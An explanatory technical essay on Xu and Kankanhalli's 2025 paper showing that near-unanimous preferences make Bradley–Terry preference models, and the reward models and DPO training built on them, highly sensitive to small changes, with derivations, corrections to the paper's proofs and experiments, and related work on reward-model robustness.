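# Xu and Kankanhalli on strong preferences and the fragility of preference models

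## How preference models turn comparisons into scores

A preference model is a statistical model of choice. It gives each option a numerical score based on comparisons in which people picked one of two options, then uses the scores to predict the results of other comparisons. Researchers in the 1920s used early preference models to measure psychological judgements and rank tournament players. Developers of AI systems now use them to train language models to give answers people like.

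Preference models are useful in large part because they can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose a chatbot has written three answers, i, j and k, to the same prompt. A hundred people compare i with k, and 90 prefer i. Another hundred compare k with j, and 70 prefer k. No one compares i with j, but the model still has to give a probability that people would prefer i to j, and it can infer it only from the two comparisons with k.

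In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) proved that when the preferences involved are close to unanimous, a small change in the probability for i against k can cause a large change in the indirect prediction for i against j. They call a prediction M-sensitive when it changes more than M times as fast as the probability it depends on, and they showed that predictions can be M-sensitive for any M, however large.

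### Scores, probabilities and the link between them

The score of option i, written s_i, is a single number. The preference probability p_ij is the probability that people choose i when they compare it with j. A link function g turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

p_ij = g(s_i − s_j)

Xu and Kankanhalli require little of g. It must rise whenever the gap rises, approach 0 and 1 at the two extremes, and have a slope that changes without jumps. It must also be symmetric, g(x) + g(−x) = 1, so that the probabilities of i beating j and of j beating i add up to one. Many curves qualify. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, for instance, uses the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve:

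p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its standard form in 1952. Zermelo worked with "playing strengths", which are the exponentials of the scores, so option i has strength e^(s_i). In these terms, the formula above is i's strength divided by the sum of the strengths of i and j.

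That version makes the chatbot example easy to do by hand. Ninety votes against ten mean that i is nine times as strong as k. Seventy against thirty mean that the strengths of k and j stand at 7 to 3. So the strengths are 63 for i, 7 for k and 3 for j, and the missing prediction is

p_ij = 63 / (63 + 3) = 0.955

The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths: 4.14, 1.95 and 1.10. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three would not change any prediction. Statisticians therefore usually fix the scale by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero.

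Under Bradley–Terry, if i beats j with probability p, the score difference s_i − s_j equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

| Preference probability | Odds | Log-odds (score difference) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.2 |

(Below one half the values repeat with a minus sign, so 0.01 has log-odds of −4.6.)

Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than one percentage point, but it requires about as large an increase in the score difference as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99. Data on people's choices are also least informative in this range. A hundred people would all agree about 37% of the time if the true probability were 0.99 (0.99 to the hundredth power), and they would probably all agree if it were 0.9999. Xu and Kankanhalli call a preference with a probability near 0 or 1 "strong" or "dominant".

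Log-odds add along a chain, because s_i − s_j is the sum of s_i − s_k and s_k − s_j. In the example, the log-odds are 2.197 for i over k and 0.847 for k over j, so they are 3.044 for i over j, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.955.

This arithmetic works only because the model has so few free parameters. Fang and colleagues point out that n options form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, but Bradley–Terry has only n−1 independent score differences to set. Ten answers make 45 pairs but leave only nine free parameters. Three answers make three pairs and leave two, so once the data have fixed p_ik and p_kj, the model determines p_ij, whether or not that value matches what people would choose.

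Because a Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, it can't represent every set of preferences. It puts the options in one order and obeys a rule called strong stochastic transitivity: if i tends to beat k and k tends to beat j, then i must beat j at least as often as the favorite wins in the more lopsided of those two pairings. In the example, the rule holds because 0.955 exceeds 0.9. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, break this rule, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

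### Rankings of three or more options

People sometimes rank several answers at once instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage an option's chance is its share of the remaining strength. For the ranking i, then k, then j:

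P(i, k, j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_k) + e^(s_j)) × e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + e^(s_j))

With strengths of 63 for i, 7 for k and 3 for j, option i comes first with probability 63/73, or 0.863. Option k then beats j with probability 7/10, so the ranking i, k, j has a probability of about 0.604. A ranking of K options needs K−1 such factors, since only one option is left for last place. With K = 2, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

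The two models also give the same probabilities for pairs. Three of the six possible rankings put i above j: (i, k, j) at 0.604, (i, j, k) at 0.259 and (k, i, j) at 0.092. Their probabilities sum to 0.955, the same figure as before.

This agreement rests on Luce's choice axiom, which assumes that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. In a standard counterexample, a commuter who is indifferent between a car and a red bus is also offered a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. The axiom implies that the commuter now chooses each vehicle one time in three, although the commuter has no reason to drive less often than before.

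### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

Zermelo calculated a separate strength for each player from the results of their games. This doesn't work for answers to prompts, because there are too many of them and most don't exist yet when the comparisons take place. A reward model is instead a neural network that takes the text of a prompt x and an answer y and computes the score, called the reward r(x, y). Because the same network scores every answer, it can score answers that no person has seen. Untested pairs like the one in the opening example are therefore normal for a reward model.

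Developers fit the network to comparisons in which a labeller preferred one answer (the winner, y_w) to another (the loser, y_l). For each comparison the training procedure computes the logistic loss on the difference between the two rewards:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)))) )

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the labeller's choice. If the network scores the chosen option 2.2 higher than the other, that probability is 0.9 and the loss is 0.105. If it scores the chosen option 2.2 lower, the probability is 0.1 and the loss is 2.303. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

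When labellers disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of labellers who chose each option. If 90% choose i over k and the model gives i probability p, the average loss is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1−p). Its slope is zero when 0.9/p = 0.1/(1−p), which gives p = 0.9, corresponding to a reward difference of about 2.2. A network flexible enough to reach that minimum on every pair would reproduce the labellers' preference probabilities exactly.

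Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the finished reward model to train a language model. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting from the original model, because without it the language model tends to find high-scoring answers that read badly.

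Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Their starting point is that the best possible solution to the penalised RLHF problem has a known form. Write π0(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and π(y) for the probability under the ideal trained model. Then π(y) is proportional to π0(y) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

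r(x, y) = β ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels and the remaining expression depends only on the language model's probabilities. DPO inserts this expression into the logistic loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Each answer still has a score, now implicit in how far training has raised or lowered its probability, and the Bradley–Terry formula still relates these scores to preferences.

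This is still standard practice in 2026. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss. Alternatives include single thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels and written critiques, but Lambert reports little use of the richer kinds of feedback. In a September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues also treat reward modelling as a leading application of Bradley–Terry, and note that the same model is used to rank chatbots from users' votes.

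Preference models have a narrower use than they once had. When a program can check an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Preferences cover the remaining judgments, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

Lambert also notes that labellers often record how much better one answer is, as on the eight-point scale in an early Anthropic interface, but training commonly reduces this judgement to a winner and a loser. "Much better" and "slightly better" become the same data, so a model trained this way can learn that a preference is strong only from how consistently labellers choose the same kind of answer.

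### The paper and its versions

Ziwei Xu and Mohan Kankanhalli, computer scientists at the National University of Singapore, posted the first version of their paper, *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Value Alignment*, on 3 October 2024. A revision added "Preference Models" to the title, and the paper appeared under that title at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The new title fits better because the theorems are about preference models and apply to the behaviour of AI systems only under further assumptions.

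The mathematics hardly changed between the versions. Both contain the same theorems about pairwise models and the same extension to Plackett–Luce. Both also report the same main experiment. Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds, then repeated the experiment with zephyr-7b-alpha.

The additions are mostly empirical:

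- a control run of the animal experiment in which one of the preferences is an even split instead of a near-certainty;
- a count of how often two public reward models express strong preferences on a widely used set of human comparisons;
- a worked case in which a small rewording of a refusal changes how a reward model ranks it against a harmful answer.

The first version uses only synthetic preferences in its experiments, so it offers no evidence about reward models in actual use. Without the control run, a reader could not tell whether the swings in the trained models were related to the strength of the preferences.

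In the revised text, Xu and Kankanhalli also added the limitation that human preferences may be non-transitive, in which case the results do not apply. They warn in a new ethics statement that someone could exploit the sensitivity to corrupt a preference model.

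## How a small change in one strong preference moves another prediction

In the chatbot example, the probability for the untested pair came from adding two log-odds. The first lemma in Xu and Kankanhalli's paper extends this step to every link function g that meets their conditions. Let g⁻¹ be the inverse of g, which turns a probability back into a score difference. Because score differences add,

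p_ij = g( g⁻¹(p_ik) + g⁻¹(p_kj) )

The prediction for i against j is therefore a function of two other probabilities, and its partial derivative with respect to either one measures how fast it changes with that probability.

### The rate of change under Bradley–Terry

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of i over j equal the odds of i over k times the odds of k over j. Turning the product back into a probability gives

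p_ij = p_ik p_kj / ( p_ik p_kj + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj) )

Call the change in p_ij per unit change in p_ik, while p_kj stays the same, the steepness of the prediction. Differentiating the formula gives

steepness = p_kj(1 − p_kj) / ( p_ik p_kj + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj) )²

Xu and Kankanhalli work with this expression, but it hides the cause of the effect. A rearrangement that they do not give brings it out. Multiplying p_ij by 1 − p_ij produces p_ik(1 − p_ik) × p_kj(1 − p_kj) over the same squared bracket. Dividing by p_ik(1 − p_ik) then leaves exactly the steepness, so

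steepness = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / [ p_ik(1 − p_ik) ]

The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The ratio is therefore large when the predicted probability for i against k is close to 0 or 1 and the one for i against j is close to 0.5.

The numerator in this form can't exceed 0.25, so the steepness can't exceed 1 / [4p_ik(1 − p_ik)]. This limit is 2.8 when p_ik is 0.9, about 25 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. If people split evenly between i and k, the limit is 1, so a small error in p_ik causes an error in p_ij that is no larger. The steepness with respect to p_kj has the same numerator, but its denominator is p_kj(1 − p_kj).

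### Two models that agree on the training data

Xu and Kankanhalli illustrate the effect with a dataset in which 99% of people prefer i to k and 2% prefer k to j. They imagine two models trained on this dataset that differ slightly because of chance or different training settings. One learns a probability of 0.9999 that i is preferred to k, and the other learns 0.9801, each about 1% away from the true figure. Both learn a probability of 0.02 that k is preferred to j.

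| p_ik | Odds of i over k | p_ij | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 49 to 1 | 0.501 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.669 | 22.4 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.995 | 48.5 |

(All rows use p_kj = 0.02. For the middle row, p_ij = 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.0098) = 0.669, and the steepness is 0.669 × 0.331 / 0.0099.)

A developer who compared the two models on pairs from the dataset would find that they differ by at most two percentage points. But for i against j, a pair not in the dataset, one model predicts that people almost certainly prefer i, while the other gives even odds. The paper misprints the 0.995 as 0.96 in one place and 0.95 in another, but Xu and Kankanhalli's conference poster correctly gives 0.9951.

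The steepness is a local rate, so it describes only small movements well. Here, lowering p_ik by 0.0099 lowers the prediction by 0.168, 17 times as much, while raising p_ik by the same amount raises the prediction by 0.326, 33 times as much.

### The two strong preferences must oppose each other

Strong preferences alone do not produce the effect. If p_ik stays at 0.99 but k beats j 98% of the time instead of 2%, both inputs are as strong as before, yet p_ij is 0.9998 and the steepness is about 0.02. An error of one percentage point in p_ik would barely change the prediction, because two large score differences in the same direction add up to an even larger one.

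In the paper's example, the log-odds are 4.60 for i over k and −3.89 for k over j, which nearly cancel, leaving 0.70 for i over j. A p_kj of 0.02 means that j beats k 98% of the time, so i and j are both far better than k. The same thing happens when both are far worse. In either case, the model ranks two answers of similar quality by comparing how far each is from a third answer of very different quality.

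The steepness exceeds 1 only when p_ij is closer to one half than p_ik is. This requires the log-odds of p_kj to have the opposite sign to those of p_ik and less than twice their magnitude. In the original chatbot example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, both log-odds are positive and the steepness is 0.48.

This makes the claim narrower than the paper's title suggests. A dataset could contain only near-unanimous preferences and still give stable predictions for most untested pairs, if those pairs were also lopsided. Predictions are unstable for closely matched options that people have compared only with something much better or much worse.

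### How common the sensitive combinations are

Every combination of p_ik and p_kj is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Xu and Kankanhalli define the M-sensitive region as the set of points where the steepness, ignoring its sign, exceeds M. Under Bradley–Terry with M above 1, the region has two parts in opposite corners of the square. In one corner p_kj is below 1/(1+M) and p_ik is above a threshold

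γ = ( 1 − p_kj − √(p_kj(1 − p_kj)/M) ) / (1 − 2p_kj)

In the other case, p_kj is above M/(1+M) and p_ik is below the threshold given by the same formula. With p_kj = 0.02 and M = 20, the threshold is 0.988, so the example's p_ik of 0.99 is just above it and inside the 20-sensitive region.

Integrating over both corners gives the region's total area:

A(M) = ½ ln( (M−1)/(M+1) ) + ( 1/(2√M) ) ln( (√M+1)/(√M−1) )

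| M | Share of the square |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.32% |

For large M the area is close to 1/(3M²), so doubling M cuts it to about a quarter. At M = 10 the area is about a third of one percent, so Xu and Kankanhalli somewhat overstate its size when they call these regions "not negligible even for fairly large values of M".

But area measures how often the effect occurs only if every combination of probabilities is equally likely, which is doubtful for two reasons. A model whose probabilities gather near 0 and 1 will have more points in the corners than the area suggests. And p_ik and p_kj are not independent, since both depend on the score of k. If k is an unusually bad answer, p_ik tends to be high and p_kj low, which is the combination that produces the effect. For three scores drawn independently from the same distribution, the differences s_i − s_k and s_k − s_j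 have a correlation of −½. So the figures in the table are probably too low for a model with widely spread scores, by an amount that depends on the spread.

### The general theorem and a gap in its proof

Theorem 1 applies to every link function that Xu and Kankanhalli allow. According to the theorem, for any M, however large, there are a p_0 and a p_kj such that p_ij is M-sensitive to p_ik whenever p_ik is between p_0 and 1.

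The proof uses the general form of the steepness, which by the chain rule is g′(x + y) / g′(x), where x = g⁻¹(p_ik), y = g⁻¹(p_kj), and g′ is the slope of g. The slope approaches zero at the extremes, so a large enough x makes the denominator arbitrarily small. To keep the numerator from shrinking, Xu and Kankanhalli choose a number δ where the slope is positive and set y = δ − x. The numerator is then always g′(δ), so the ratio exceeds any M when x is large enough.

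But this y changes with x. In the proof, p_kj moves towards 0 as p_ik approaches 1, to keep the two in balance. The theorem's wording suggests that a single p_kj works for every p_ik above p_0, and the poster makes this explicit by writing p_kj as a fixed value inside the function.

Whether the theorem holds as stated depends on how quickly the link function levels off. Holding p_kj at 0.02 gives these values for the logistic curve of Bradley–Terry, the normal curve of Thurstone–Mosteller and the cumulative Cauchy curve, g(x) = ½ + arctan(x)/π, which satisfies all of the paper's stated assumptions:

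| p_ik | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 254 |
| 0.99 | 22.4 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.9999 | 48.5 | 252 | 1.01 |
| Approaching 1 | 49 | no limit | 1 |

With the logistic link, the steepness rises towards a limit of (1 − p_kj)/p_kj, which is 49 here. The theorem still holds, because choosing a fixed p_kj below 1/(1+M) makes this limit greater than M. With the normal link, the steepness is e^(−xy − y²/2), which grows without bound as x increases if y is negative, so any fixed p_kj below one half works. The theorem fails for the Cauchy link, because the steepness is (1 + x²) / (1 + (x + y)²), which tends to 1 for every fixed y. No choice of p_kj can therefore keep it above 2, for example, as the strong preference approaches certainty.

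A weaker statement still holds for all the allowed link functions. For any M, some combination of p_ik and p_kj has a steepness above M. The first row of the Cauchy column is an example. The weaker statement is enough for the paper's main message, and the paper's Bradley–Terry results don't depend on the general theorem.

The proof also uses a lemma that the slope of g must tend to zero at both extremes. The paper assumes only that the slope is continuous, which is not enough, because a continuous slope could have ever-narrower spikes that never get shorter. Farkas and Wegner (2014), in *Variations on Barbălat's Lemma*, prove that the conclusion does follow if the slope is uniformly continuous, which rules out such spikes. All three curves in the table meet this condition.

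### The log-odds objection

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still deny that the model amplifies anything. In log-odds, the prediction is the sum of the two inputs. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds of i over k raises the log-odds of i over j by 0.1, whether the preferences are strong or weak. On this view, the example looks alarming only because probabilities make a huge change in the input look small. The odds rise 101-fold between 0.99 and 0.9999, and a good prediction should reflect that.

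The objection describes the model correctly. The steepness formula converts between units. Dividing by p_ik(1 − p_ik) turns a change in probability into a change in log-odds, the addition leaves that change unaltered, and multiplying by p_ij(1 − p_ij) turns it back into a change in probability. But the objection doesn't account for the fact that developers estimate preferences from people's choices, which give imprecise estimates of the log-odds when a probability is near 0 or 1.

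If n people compare two options, the standard error of the observed proportion is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p(1−p) converts this to log-odds:

standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √( n p(1−p) )

With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.2 when p is 0.5 and 1.0 when p is 0.99. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use the same relation to explain why some RLHF methods need so much data. The error in a score is roughly the error in a probability divided by the slope of the logistic curve, so it grows exponentially with the gap between the two answers' scores. They warn against always comparing a model's new answers with those of a much weaker model. The new answers nearly always win, even when they are mediocre, so the labels contain little information about how to improve them. This is the same as Xu and Kankanhalli's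 example, with the weak model's answer as k.

Suppose 100 people judge each link in the example. The variances, or squared standard errors, are 1/(100 × 0.0099) = 1.01 for i against k and 1/(100 × 0.0196) = 0.51 for k against j. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, combine such variances by treating the comparisons as an electrical network, in which each compared pair is a wire with resistance 1/(n p(1−p)). They prove that, for large, well-connected networks, the variance of an estimated score difference is the resistance between the two options. Resistances in series add, so the variance for i against j is 1.52 and the standard error is 1.23.

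The log-odds of i over j are 0.70. The range within one standard error is −0.53 to 1.94, which puts p_ij between 0.37 and 0.87, so the two hundred judgements do not settle which answer people prefer. A hundred direct comparisons of i with j would have narrowed the range for p_ij to between 0.62 and 0.71. The two hundred comparisons with k give an estimate with about the same variance as three direct comparisons would.

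This sensitivity comes from the strong preferences, not from comparing i and j indirectly through k. If k were an answer of middling quality, with i beating k 58.7% of the time and k beating j equally often, the predicted probability that i beats j would still be 0.669. But with 100 comparisons of each of those two pairs, the range would be 0.60 to 0.73.

The range of 0.37 to 0.87 is, if anything, too narrow, because the standard-error formula is only approximate with one or two dissenting votes. In the example, i leads k by 99 votes to 1 and j leads k by 98 to 2. If one more voter had preferred k to i, the two leads would have been equal and p_ij would have been 0.5. If the lone dissenter had sided with the majority, i would have won all its comparisons. In that case, as Fang and colleagues point out, i's estimated score goes to infinity, and p_ij goes to 1.

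Such unanimous results would be common. If the true probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98, at least one of i and j would win all 100 of its comparisons with k in 45% of samples, and the usual fitting method would then have no finite solution. Statisticians avoid this by penalising large scores, but the prediction for i against j then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

Mistaken labels cause similar errors, and collecting more labels doesn't help. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.02, so that p_ij should be 0.995, and labellers choose the wrong option 1% of the time. The observed proportions then approach 0.9899 and 0.0296, and the predicted p_ij drops to 0.75. The same error rate would change a true preference of 0.6 to 0.598.

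The objection's success therefore depends on the kind of disturbance. Miscounts and misclicks change probabilities, and strong preferences are fragile to such changes. But strong preferences would be no more fragile than weak ones if a disturbance shifted score differences directly, by the same amount whatever their size. For example, if retraining a network with a new random seed shifted the difference between i and k by 0.3, p_ij would move by at most 0.075, because the logistic curve is never steeper than ¼.

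## What the experiments on trained models show

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested experimentally whether language models trained on strong preferences are as sensitive as the preference models in their theorems.

### Dogs, cats and birds

Xu and Kankanhalli wrote templates for questions that ask which of two animals the model prefers. Each training sample combined a question with a chosen answer that favoured one animal and a rejected answer that favoured the other. In one series of 21 datasets, the chosen answer favoured dog over cat in 99% of the samples that compared them. Across the series, the share of cat-bird samples whose chosen answer favoured cat rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. No sample compared dog with bird.

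A language model may already favour dogs, so Xu and Kankanhalli repeated the series with the animals in all six possible orders. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, which produced 378 models. They then asked each model to choose 200 times between dog and bird and 200 times between cat and bird (or the matching pairs in the other orders). They took the share of answers that favoured an animal as the model's learned preference probability.

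These probabilities swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the training data. Some models that gave the same probability for one pair gave very different probabilities for the other. Zephyr-7b-alpha, a chat model from Hugging Face, produced similar swings under the same settings. In the control run, which used only Llama and split dog and cat evenly, the preference for dog over bird tended to change in proportion to the preference for cat over bird, according to Xu and Kankanhalli's poster.

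But Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large changes fell outside the region where the formula predicts them. They suggest that existing biases in the language models and difficulties in optimisation may be responsible, and leave the question to future work. They think this doesn't contradict their conclusions, because the analysis depends only on the probabilities a model ends up with. That is a good defence of the theorems, which are mathematics and need no experiment, but a weaker defence of the experiment, because whatever causes large changes outside the region could also cause them inside it.

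For these datasets, Bradley–Terry predicts that if dog beats cat 99% of the time, the odds of dog over bird are 99 times the odds of cat over bird. The two odds are equal if dog and cat each win half the time against each other.

| Cat over bird, in the data | Predicted dog over bird, main run | Predicted dog over bird, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (not in the experiment) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
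| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The experiment barely samples the effect it is meant to demonstrate. Most of the predicted change in the preference for dog over bird occurs as the preference for cat over bird goes from 0 to 0.05, which are neighbouring settings in the experiment. The prediction changes faster than the preference for cat over bird only while that preference is below 0.091. Just two of the 21 settings are in that range, and one of them is 0, where the samples are unanimous and Bradley–Terry has no finite solution. Over the 19 settings from 0.10 upwards, the prediction rises only from 0.92 to 1.

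DPO itself would produce other jumps, even without strong preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli set β to 0.1, so in DPO's ideal solution a score difference shifts the log-odds of the language model's answers by ten times as much. If a model starts out indifferent between cats and birds and 55% of the samples favour cats, the log-odds are 0.2 in the data and 2.0 in the trained model, which picks cats 88% of the time. If 45% of the samples favour cats, it picks them 12% of the time. Two steps in the data, from 45% to 55%, can therefore produce this jump for a pair that is in the training data. A single pass through the data may stop short of the ideal solution, but the direction of the effect is the same. Xu and Kankanhalli write that the training settings are unimportant for reproducing their result, but this looks wrong for the size of the jumps.

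This use of DPO also departs from the theory. DPO scores an answer together with its prompt, and "dog or cat?" is a different prompt from "dog or bird?", so the loss function doesn't require "dog" to score the same in both. The Bradley–Terry formula links the three pairs only to the extent that the network's scores carry over from one question to the next. The control suggests that they do to some degree, since models trained to treat dogs and cats as equals also treated them alike when the alternative was a bird.

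A sharper test would use finely spaced settings below 0.05. For example, setting cat over bird to 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05 gives predictions of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.84 for dog over bird. The test would also calculate DPO's implicit scores from the model's answer probabilities rather than from sampled answers, which include the tenfold multiplication. As of December 2026, no test of this kind and no replication of the original experiment appear to have been published.

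### Strong preferences in two reward models

The sensitivity would matter little if reward models rarely produced strong preferences, so Xu and Kankanhalli checked how often two public models did. One was Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the other was a much smaller OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa language model. They ran both on the 8,552 test pairs of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which a labeller chose one of two replies. For each pair, they converted the difference between the two replies' scores into a probability that the chosen reply is better.

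| Probability for the chosen reply | Nemotron | OpenAssistant DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,184 | 22 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 363 | 62 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 3,636 | 7,037 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1,574 | 1,264 |
| 0.99 and above | 1,795 | 167 |

If preference probabilities below 0.10 or at least 0.90 count as strong, Nemotron has a strong preference on 57% of the pairs and the DeBERTa model on 18%.

These model outputs do not measure how far people agree. When a well-calibrated model puts at least 90% on one reply, the labeller should disagree at most one time in ten. In the table, Nemotron's strong preferences contradict the label in 1,547 of 4,916 cases (31%), and the DeBERTa model's do so in 84 of 1,515 (about 6%).

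Labeling errors may explain some of the disagreement. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work estimating that over 25% of the feedback in hh-rlhf is inconsistent. Nemotron could therefore be right about many of the pairs where it contradicts a label. But if people are that inconsistent, their preferences on these pairs are also much weaker than Nemotron's probabilities imply.

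Xu and Kankanhalli attribute the extreme probabilities to the spread of the scores. If scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the difference between two scores has variance 2σ². When σ² is at most 1, the distribution of the resulting probabilities has a single peak at one half. Above 1, the peak splits in two, and the two peaks move towards 0 and 1 as σ² grows. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so large differences, such as 5 and 15, all give probabilities above 99%.

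On this assumption, the counts of strong preferences imply how widely each model's score differences are spread. A strong preference requires a difference of more than 2.2 in either direction. For 57% of Nemotron's differences to be that large, their standard deviation must be about 3.9. For 18% of the DeBERTa model's, it must be about 1.6. Dividing all of Nemotron's scores by 2.4 would therefore reduce its count of strong preferences to roughly the DeBERTa model's without changing the ranking of any pair. Benchmarks that check only which reply scores higher can't detect this difference in scale.

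Nemotron's training may explain its wide spread. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings, and discarded the 10% of tasks on which even those three differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Each remaining pair entered training with a single winner and no record of dissenting votes. In the logistic loss, dissenting votes stop a score difference from growing, so training on data without them does little to keep differences small. Wang and colleagues also multiplied the loss by 2 for "better" and by 3 for "much better", which gives the most lopsided pairs the most weight in training.

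The counts still don't measure how often predictions are sensitive, because that requires three answers to the same prompt and hh-rlhf has only two. For a rough estimate, we can draw three scores independently from a normal distribution with the spread worked out above and apply the steepness formula. With Nemotron's spread, about one triple in six has a steepness above 10, far more than the area of the sensitive region suggests. With the DeBERTa model's spread, fewer than one in a hundred do.

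### The reworded reply

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for harm in an actual reward model. They took a harmful request from hh-rlhf with two replies. One asks the user's reasons for wanting to know, and the other is a long, harmful answer. They reworded the first reply by adding a sentence that expresses reluctance to help, and condensed the harmful answer into a short, vague one. Nemotron then scored all four. Converting their probabilities back into log-odds recovers the score differences:

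| Comparison | Probability | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply over long harmful answer | 0.9993 | 7.25 |
| Reworded reply over long harmful answer | 0.9820 | 4.00 |
| Long harmful answer over short harmful answer | 0.0141 | −4.25 |
| Original reply over short harmful answer | 0.9526 | 3.00 |
| Reworded reply over short harmful answer | 0.4378 | −0.25 |

The added sentence lowers the probability of beating the long answer by less than two percentage points, but lowers the probability of beating the short answer from 0.95 to 0.44. With the added sentence, a reply that doesn't help the user scores below a harmful one.

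Xu and Kankanhalli present this as an example of the sensitivity, but the last two rows can be calculated from the first three, since 7.25 − 4.25 is 3 and 4 − 4.25 is −0.25. Any model that gives each answer a single score passes this test, however good or bad its scores are. The final comparison would also give 0.4378 if the long answer didn't exist, because Nemotron scores the reworded reply and the short answer directly.

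In the test, adding one sentence to the reply cut its score by 3.25, which divides its odds by 26 against every opponent. The reworded reply would win only 4% of the time against an answer that had been level with the original. The fall looks small in the second row only because the original reply was so far ahead of the long answer. So the strong preference did not cause the drop, but it would hide the drop from a developer who checked only that comparison.

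The reworded reply arguably deserves a somewhat lower score, since it is more awkward than the original. Xu and Kankanhalli leave the reason for the drop outside the scope of their work. They also chose a pair with a probability of at least 0.99 and rewrote the replies until they got the numbers they needed, so the example proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that in *reWordBench*. They took a standard benchmark of good and bad responses and altered the inputs in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or changing the layout. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate. Changing only the answer format of mathematical problems could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. They also trained their own reward model. Paraphrasing lowered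 its accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on most kinds of prompt, but by 12 points on safety prompts, where the choice is typically between refusing and complying.

Wu and colleagues trained that model to predict people's ratings of individual responses, without the Bradley–Terry loss. It was still brittle to rewording, which suggests that the problem comes from how networks process text. A different preference model would probably not fix it.

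### Two votes out of 57,477

Another result about Bradley–Terry, this one on real human data, looks at first like a confirmation. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the chatbots by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in one dataset was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 trade places at the top.

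This fragility comes from small score differences, not the large ones behind the fragility Xu and Kankanhalli describe. The two versions of GPT-4 were almost level, so a tiny change reversed their order. The predicted probability that one beats the other barely changed, but it crossed one half. When Huang and colleagues took out all the second-placed model's matches, so that the leader's nearest rival was further behind, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. Without the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63.

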